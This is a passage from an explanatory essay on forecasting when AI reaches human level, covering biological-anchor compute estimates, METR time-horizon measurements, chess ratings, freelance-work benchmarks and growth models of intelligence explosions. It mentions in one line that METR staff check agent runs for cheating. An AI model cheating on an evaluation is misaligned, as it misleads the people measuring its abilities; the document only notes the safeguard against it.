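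He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky argued that biology uses computing too differently for the anchors to supply the missing number. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to work in a few slow steps with billions of cells active at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence, and some tasks take far fewer operations that way. Brains also use about half a million times as much energy as the physical minimum, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect their algorithms to be near any limit either. Developers correct a network's errors directly, whereas evolution proceeds by random changes, and the helpful ones persist.

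These differences show that matching the brain's computation is not necessary, but not how much less would be enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky tentatively placed the compute needed for training somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution, and expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. Cotra's anchors cover the same range, so the two disagreed less about the range than about whether averaging within it gives a useful date.

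Yudkowsky also used Moravec as a warning. In the dialogue, he describes Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as predicting strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second. A commenter replied that this was probably a misreading. Moravec had written that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the power of a human brain before 2010 and a personal computer would have it by 2030. The Virginia Tech cluster met the supercomputer forecast by 2004.

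Other readers found in the book the heading "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028, though they disagreed about whether it referred to intelligent machines or only to their hardware. They also found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. With this correction, Yudkowsky can no longer cite a failed prediction, but his three-factor argument applies just as well to predictions of 2028 or 2038.

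### Limits on the date, and a parody

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but still found the anchors useful. His reply on the blog Cold Takes, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues that if a training run as large as evolution would very probably work, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford one, and a better method would only make it arrive sooner. Cotra estimated a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. She noted that evolution wasted computation, because animal populations were much larger than an efficient search would need and survival often depended on luck.

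The evolution figure is not an upper limit, however. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the figure counts only the computing inside animals' brains. Animals evolved in a world that already had weather, food, predators and physics, but a developer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate an environment too. A simple simulation might need little computing, but nobody knows how simple it could be.

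*Forecasting humans becoming generally intelligent with biological anchors* (Guzey, 2022) also parodies Karnofsky's defence. It treats computers as the standard for intelligence and asks when people will reach it. An Apple M2 chip performs 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Guzey puts a person at about 0.01 FLOP/s, because one sum took him 100 seconds. He puts *Homo erectus* at 0.0001 FLOP/s a million years ago, declines to explain how he measured this, and concludes that humans cannot become generally intelligent for another 10¹⁶ years.

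The arithmetic is deliberately bad. Growth of a hundredfold in a million years is tenfold every 500,000 years, and the gap is 14.6 factors of ten, so his inputs actually give about 7 million years. Guzey says in a note that he checked the errors and they do not affect his conclusions. The joke works because measuring one kind of system in a unit taken from another can make it look hopeless, and a long calculation can make an invented input look respectable. Carlsmith partly avoided the first problem by asking how much computing would be enough. The second applies to several of Cotra's inputs, which she openly described as guesses.

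### Training runs since 2020

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, a third of the unadjusted lifetime figure. DeepMind's Chinchilla took 6 × 10²³ in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the lifetime figure. The largest training runs had therefore passed that figure by then at the latest.

Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing speed, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, implies that a brain performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime. AlphaStar's training compute had passed the bottom of this lifetime range by 2019, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, passed the top in early 2025. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 come from *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), in a footnote that the AI model Claude wrote, citing Epoch AI.

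If the largest runs have kept doubling every 5.2 months since GPT-4.5, they would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, or 2,000 lifetimes. Individual models can fall well below this trend. GPT-5, for example, was released after GPT-4.5 but trained with only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to count later improvements. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about a fifth of her short-horizon anchor and well above her adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP, which effective compute passed around the beginning of 2025.

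When these models passed the lifetime mark, they could do a great deal but did not match people at everything. In July 2024 the evaluation group METR found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed at about the level of a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. By early 2026 the best models could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. World economic growth is still far below 30% a year.

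This counts against the unadjusted lifetime anchor, at least with the software of 2023. It is weak evidence against Cotra's full model, which gave the lifetime anchor a probability of 5%. The rival model has done worse so far. It equates a human brain with 10²⁵ operations of training, and GPT-4 was trained with twice that many but lacked a person's general abilities. The rival model's author allowed that new algorithms might be needed as well as scale, and the forecast for 2032 could still prove correct.

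### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) concludes that Cotra forecast spending and computing prices fairly accurately. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. By Alexander's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold her forecast implied.

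John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives a similar gap between growth rates, 12-fold instead of 2.5-fold. It revises Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. To show how much the growth rate matters, the next table applies the crossing formula to Cotra's anchors at each of Crox's two rates, starting from GPT-3 in 2020.

| Anchor | Crossing at 2.5-fold a year | Crossing at 12-fold a year |
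|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2039 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2064 | 2036 |

At the slower rate, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date close to Cotra's original median. At the faster rate, it gives 2030, and even the evolution anchor gives 2036. The later dates in the last column are probably too early, because Crox expects that training budgets cannot keep growing at their recent pace beyond about 2030.

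Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithms. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2.5 years because researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined task more easily than a broad one. But AlexNet's performance was already an easy target, and later research found faster progress on harder tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time for language models, ranging from six to eight months.

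The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which another model may already have reached, halves every two months. If that rate also applied to the most advanced models and had held since 2020, effective compute would have crossed the medium-horizon anchor by about 2025. Either matching existing models is much easier than advancing the frontier, or the anchor is too low.

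Alexander thinks the anchors themselves did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* replies that absurd estimates at both ends should reduce confidence in the middle. Its main example is the evolution anchor, which depends mostly on how much computing nematodes do, a quantity with no clear bearing on how human intelligence evolved. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two, but not when one is unrelated to the answer.

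The same essay argues that Cotra's model missed a change in method. Since 2024, developers have improved models partly by letting them do more computation while answering a question. Each earlier version of GPT had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Alexander considers this change too small to explain the error. One commenter estimated that it was equivalent to about two years of progress, but added that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

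Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) quotes David Schneider-Joseph, who points out that Cotra relied partly on other technologies, such as dialysis machines and solar panels, to estimate how inefficient AI was compared with the brain. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet she treats the answer as a measurement of AI in 2020 and applies algorithmic progress from that year onwards. If the true starting point was a thousand times better or worse than she assumed, the crossing moves by nearly three years at the faster growth rate and seven and a half at the slower one.

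Crox's update replaces the biological requirement with an estimate that AI systems in 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Full automation then needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with the 10³⁶ Davidson assumed. This lower requirement, together with faster growth, moves the forecast from 2040 to around 2030. The forecast is now based on what AI systems can do, but Crox found it hard to support the 2.5% with evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

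## Trends in performance on the same tasks as people

Giving people and machines the same tasks measures what AI systems can do, whereas Crox's 2.5% is a judgement. It also removes the need to estimate how much computing a brain does, because both curves use the same unit. Chess has the longest record of such comparisons, and the curves crossed there in 1997.

### The chess crossing

Moravec charted the ratings of the best chess programs from about 800 in 1956, a level he labelled "infant", to over 2,700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A player who is D rating points ahead of an opponent can expect to score

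1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win. Every 400 points therefore multiply the odds by ten. The programs gained 1,900 points in 41 years, or about 46 a year. At that pace, each year's best program would score 57% against the previous year's, and the programs' odds against an unchanging opponent would double every 2.6 years. The ratings of the best human players rose much more slowly, so their curve was almost flat.

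The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. On a straight line through Moravec's endpoints, programs had reached a rating of about 1,350 by 1968, less than a third of the way from the first endpoint to the last. That year David Levy, the Scottish champion, bet McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil extrapolated the ratings and expected a machine to beat the best human players by 2000. He was right, but programs had already covered about four-fifths of the distance by 1990, whereas Simon and Newell had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

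The date also depends on which people the machines have to beat. If an ordinary club player has a rating of 1,500, the same straight line passes that level in 1971, 26 years before it reaches the champion. Club players and champions have brains of about the same size, so a forecast based on the brain's computing power would have given the same date for both.

Moravec credited most of this progress to a ten-million-fold increase in search, which amounts to 23 doublings. If extra search explained the whole improvement, each doubling would have added about 82 rating points. The true figure is lower, because programmers also found better ways to judge positions and stored known openings and endgames. To predict the date of the crossing from the growth in computing, a forecaster would also have needed to know how many rating points each doubling added.

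When Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, he assumed that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which "hardly anyone else" could match. The same reasoning gives an odd result for a club player rated 1,200 points below Kasparov. That player would match a machine with about 1/26,000 of Deep Blue's search, which implies an efficiency of one in 800,000. If the assumed efficiency can vary this much, almost any estimate of the brain's computing power would fit the match result.

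Deep Blue reached 3 million MIPS only when processing chess moves, and its general-purpose part ran at about 1,000 MIPS. Moravec expected machines to start matching people in more common skills once general-purpose computers passed 3 million MIPS. The two graphics cards used to train the 2012 image classifier had a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, almost exactly that level. His timing for vision was good, even though his argument from Kasparov's efficiency was weak.

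### How METR measures a time horizon

Most work has no equivalent of a chess rating. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, with length measured in human working time. They called the result the 50% time horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

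1. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed.
3. Each AI agent attempts every task six times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

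Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

For example, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), puts its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The two horizons are 2.5 doublings apart, which makes β about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%.

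The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR wants tasks in which later steps depend on what the worker learned earlier, such as debugging a complex system.

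The first five estimates in the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
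| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated shorter doubling times for recent models, at 4.3 months for those released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

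Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast much slower growth. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and saw a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A working week is 40 hours, so the result in November was already near the top of her range. The trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given less than 20 hours.

### When the horizon reaches a month

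The time-horizon chart has no human curve, so a forecaster chooses a task length and calculates when the machine curve will reach it. A working month is about 167 hours, or 4.2 working weeks, so a model must double its horizon about 2.1 times to go from one week to one month. If models reach a one-week horizon in November 2026 and the horizon then doubles every 3.6 months, the crossing comes seven months later, in mid-2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, it comes in early 2028.

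The same calculation in early 2025 would have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, 7.4 doublings short of the crossing. At seven months per doubling, the predicted crossing would have been in mid-2029. Faster growth has moved that date about two years earlier, and the change took less than two years.

These dates are for tasks that a model completes half the time, which would be poor performance for an employee. If GPT-5's β also applies to newer models, 80% success requires 2.5 more doublings than 50% success, and 99% requires 8.1 more.

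| Chance of completing a month-long task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80% | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 99% | End of 2029 | Late 2032 |

METR responds to the objection about the threshold by pointing out that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On the curve above, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds, but this estimate extends the curve far beyond the tasks around the 50% level, so the last row of the table is the least reliable.

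A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. GPT-5 falls in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one AI on one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Rerunning the agent often does not help, but an employer who learns which tasks it can do may get much better than 50% reliability from it.

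### How far the horizons can be trusted

The choice of tasks affects the results even when the models stay the same. In early January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cited a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of the month, METR had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks are better but differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

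Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In the 2026 suite, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. METR warns on its time-horizon page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million.

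*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between workers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move a crossing by only about four months. An error that grew with task length could matter more, because it would change the doubling time itself. This would happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger workers, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

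Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on METR's chart.

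They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated an ability score for each AI that does not depend on how long tasks take people, and after rescaling, it followed METR's published trend almost exactly. The steady progress therefore appears real, but converting it into hours is less certain. Longer tasks might include another range of lengths over which difficulty barely changes, or one over which it rises steeply, and either would change the predicted date when AIs can complete month-long tasks.

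The tasks are also less messy than most work. METR writes that its two-hour tasks are best compared with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone familiar with a project would often need less time. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

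*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that horizons at 80% success inferred from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts OpenAI's horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at 9. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. Even if each doubling takes 3.6 months, the crossing comes in autumn 2029 instead of spring 2028. If each takes seven months, it comes in spring 2032. Naam expects an even longer delay because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

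His comparison is indirect, because he estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, instead of using METR's own measurements. He also discusses the objections that this index may be unsuitable and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Differences in context could explain part of the gap, since a job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors much longer. Still, METR's own results on messy tasks support the same conclusion, and a 33-fold gap is too large to ignore when using the benchmark trend to make forecasts about jobs.

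METR looked for the same trend in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The method works poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that, for questions about videos, the time people need only weakly predicts whether an AI will succeed.

### Rising water and many crossing dates

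In 1998, Moravec illustrated this unevenness by comparing human abilities to a landscape and advancing computers to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The lowlands had begun to flood half a century earlier, when machines replaced human calculators. He expected the peaks to be submerged within another half century, by about 2048.

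The heights reflect how hard each task is for machines compared with people. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) explains why the same task can be much harder for one than for the other. Evolution refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abilities such as calculation and formal reasoning are probably less than 100,000 years old. So people find it easy to tie a shoelace, even though the nervous system has to process millions of signals, but struggle to multiply large numbers, which a pocket calculator does far better than any person.

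By late 2026 AI had reached human level in much of theorem proving. Retraction Watch's October article *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Moravec placed chess and theorem proving at similar heights in his landscape, but nearly 30 years separate Deep Blue's victory from these results. The landscape gives a plausible order for the crossings but not their dates.

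AI agents can now do some paid remote work as well as human professionals. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

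That is a 16-fold rise in about a year. Because a percentage cannot exceed 100, the trend is easier to extend using the odds of success, which have no upper limit. The odds rose 27-fold, doubling about every 2.6 months. If an agent's work were as good as the professional's on average, judges should find it at least as good on half the projects or more. At the recent pace, the best model would reach 50% around the end of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% in the same table, and a trend drawn through that score reaches 50% in mid-2027. Each estimate uses only two points, so neither date is very reliable.

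Machines are further behind at controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models operate a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A simulation leaves out many difficulties of running a physical robot, so this result is weak evidence about when machines will match people at housework or construction.

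### Whether "human level" names one line

Because the crossings are spread over decades, giving a single date for "human-level AI" requires combining them somehow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports scores on a framework that covers ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 57% in 2025. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But the total combines high scores in mathematics and general knowledge with low ones in long-term memory and speed. A total of 100% requires full marks in every domain, so the date depends on the last domain to reach them, which the average does little to predict.

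The same paper treats METR's doubling time as the growth rate of capability in general. It projects that AI in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, while noting that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. The projection supports only the narrower conclusion that a 2030 model could complete tasks about 5,000 times as long as GPT-4 could. Nobody has shown that a task ten times as long requires ten times as much ability, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is evidence that it does not.

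Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can support statements about how many times better one AI is than another. Such statements would need a scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores can rank models, but a small rise in score may be a large gain in ability or almost none. Lewis suggests that on a test of making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and further gains would matter much less.

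Lewis's objection applies mainly to extrapolations and to claims that progress is accelerating, and less to crossings that have already happened. A result on the same task was enough to show that Deep Blue had caught up with Kasparov, and stretching or compressing the rating scale would not have changed who won. But to predict the date in advance, a forecaster had to assume that ratings would keep rising in a straight line.

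Korteling and colleagues reject human intelligence as the standard for judging machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve complex goals and regard the human kind as one of many possible forms, with a limited working memory and systematic biases. They consider it a mistake to ask when machines will reach the human level, because machines will have different strengths and weaknesses. They also note that people tend to redefine "real" intelligence as whatever machines cannot yet do, which would keep postponing the crossing. Deciding whether a machine can replace a particular worker still requires comparing the two, but only on that job, so it doesn't require a general scale.

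The sharpest disagreement in 2026 is about how far AI's abilities on different tasks will keep diverging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly, but with a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifiable tasks have answers that a program can check, so developers can reward a model for each correct answer during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works well. It cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up.

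METR's newest tests include work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a similar test using Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of the six lead its capabilities index.

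These results show a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. According to Faisal, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on the evaluation-design task a year earlier and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which also compares finished work with a professional's instead of checking for one correct answer, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year. But the index's freelance projects come with a client's instructions, which makes them easier to judge than a choice of what to research.

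If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work, models may match people at open-ended work some time after they match them at programming. If the skills carry over only weakly, the gap between those dates will widen. METR has too few judgement tasks so far to predict how fast models will improve on them.

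## Whether machine growth stays exponential

METR's trend is only about two doublings short of month-long tasks, so a small change in its shape would hardly move the date it reaches them. Forecasts for decades ahead depend much more on the shape of the curve. Several authors have tried to derive that shape from equations for what drives machine growth. Small differences in their assumptions produce a steady exponential, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, or one that levels off below the human level.

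### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and that better computers help people add to knowledge proportionally faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

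dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it.

Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, which he expects to grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at the rate c₂NV, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If resources double every ten years, the growth rate does too, so the doubling time halves over the same period.

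Kurzweil's price formula also has this form, and chip prices since then are evidence against it. Spending on chips has soared, so the equation implies that computing per dollar should have kept accelerating. Instead, its doubling time has lengthened since the late 1990s. The equation has no term for the difficulty of designing and making better chips, which has apparently increased.

In a third version, knowledge grows in proportion to a power of itself:

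dW/dt = W^a

If a is greater than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil rejected this version because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. He preferred to add a term W × ln W, reasoning that each member of a network benefits in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. That produces another double exponential, which grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

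### Several curves from the same start

Suppose again that machines start a thousandfold behind biology and are growing fast enough to double in two years. Their starting growth rate, g, is then 0.347 per year. If the growth stays exponential, they catch up in 19.9 years. If it is instead proportional to the square of their level A, then

dA/dt = gA², so A = 1/(1 − gt)

Starting from 1, A reaches 1,000 when gt is 0.999, after 2.9 years. It reaches infinity one day later.

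A logistic curve starts in the same way but has a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

If the ceiling is 500, half the biological level, the curves never cross. The next table adds some intermediate cases.

| Growth law | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | 1,000,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square root of A | 177 | About 5,800 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 500 | Never | Never |
| Logistic, ceiling at 2,000 | 21.9 | Never |
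| Exponential | 19.9 | 39.9 |
| Proportional to A^1.1 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| Double exponential, growth rate doubling every ten years | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Proportional to A² | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A forecaster who underestimates the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand will predict the crossing 20 years too early if machine growth is exponential, but only one day too early if it follows the square law. Under the square law, the long dispute about how much computing a brain does would hardly matter, and the date would depend almost entirely on the starting growth rate and the exponent.

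Early data may not show which curve applies. After ten years, the exponential has reached 32 and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 500 has reached 30, a difference of 6% that most measures of AI are too imprecise to detect. The exponential crosses the biological level ten years later, but the logistic curve never reaches it.

### Returns on improvement

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August 2026 paper by Toby Ord of Oxford University, examines what determines which of these cases occurs. The usual model is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is AI capability and r measures the return on improvement. If AI becomes twice as capable, it improves 2^r times as fast. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and slower than exponential when r is smaller. When r is larger, capability reaches infinity in finite time.

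Economists' models of research suggest where r might come from. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run it, so that the amount of AI research labour is C × A. Two effects reduce what that labour achieves. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so output rises only with labour to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, by an amount β. With C fixed, the combined result is

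r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is explosive if λ exceeds β. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 1.5, which makes λ about 0.58. If β is 0.5, r is 1.08 and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 0.7, r is 0.88 and growth is slower than exponential. Nobody can measure λ or β for AI research precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that an AI would get high returns from improving itself, but he also sets out the case for poor returns. That case is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains the natural logarithm of that, it gains 6.908 units. Adding the gain to its work raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds barely increase it.

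Felten drew a similar lesson for Princeton CITP from the linear rise in chess ratings. If designing better machines is like chess, so that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows barely faster than linearly. But Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, and it is unclear whether skill at designing machines would grow like the ratings or like the odds.

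Yudkowsky argues for high returns from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence had not become exponentially harder to find. He adds that people never used the benefits of science or farming to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could apply each gain to its own software and hardware. This difference is a good reason to expect more feedback in machines than in human history. The evolutionary comparison is weaker evidence, because engineers do not search for designs the way evolution does, and Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison oversimplified.

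### The time each improvement takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each new AI system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so the curve cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements are.

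A longer generation time also delays an ordinary crossing. If the machines in the square-law example apply their improvements only once a year, they catch up after seven years instead of 2.9. With a six-month generation time, they catch up after five years.

The first nuclear reactor is a physical example of the same effect. Yudkowsky writes that each generation of neutrons in Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. The pile's output took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, with the same multiplication, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

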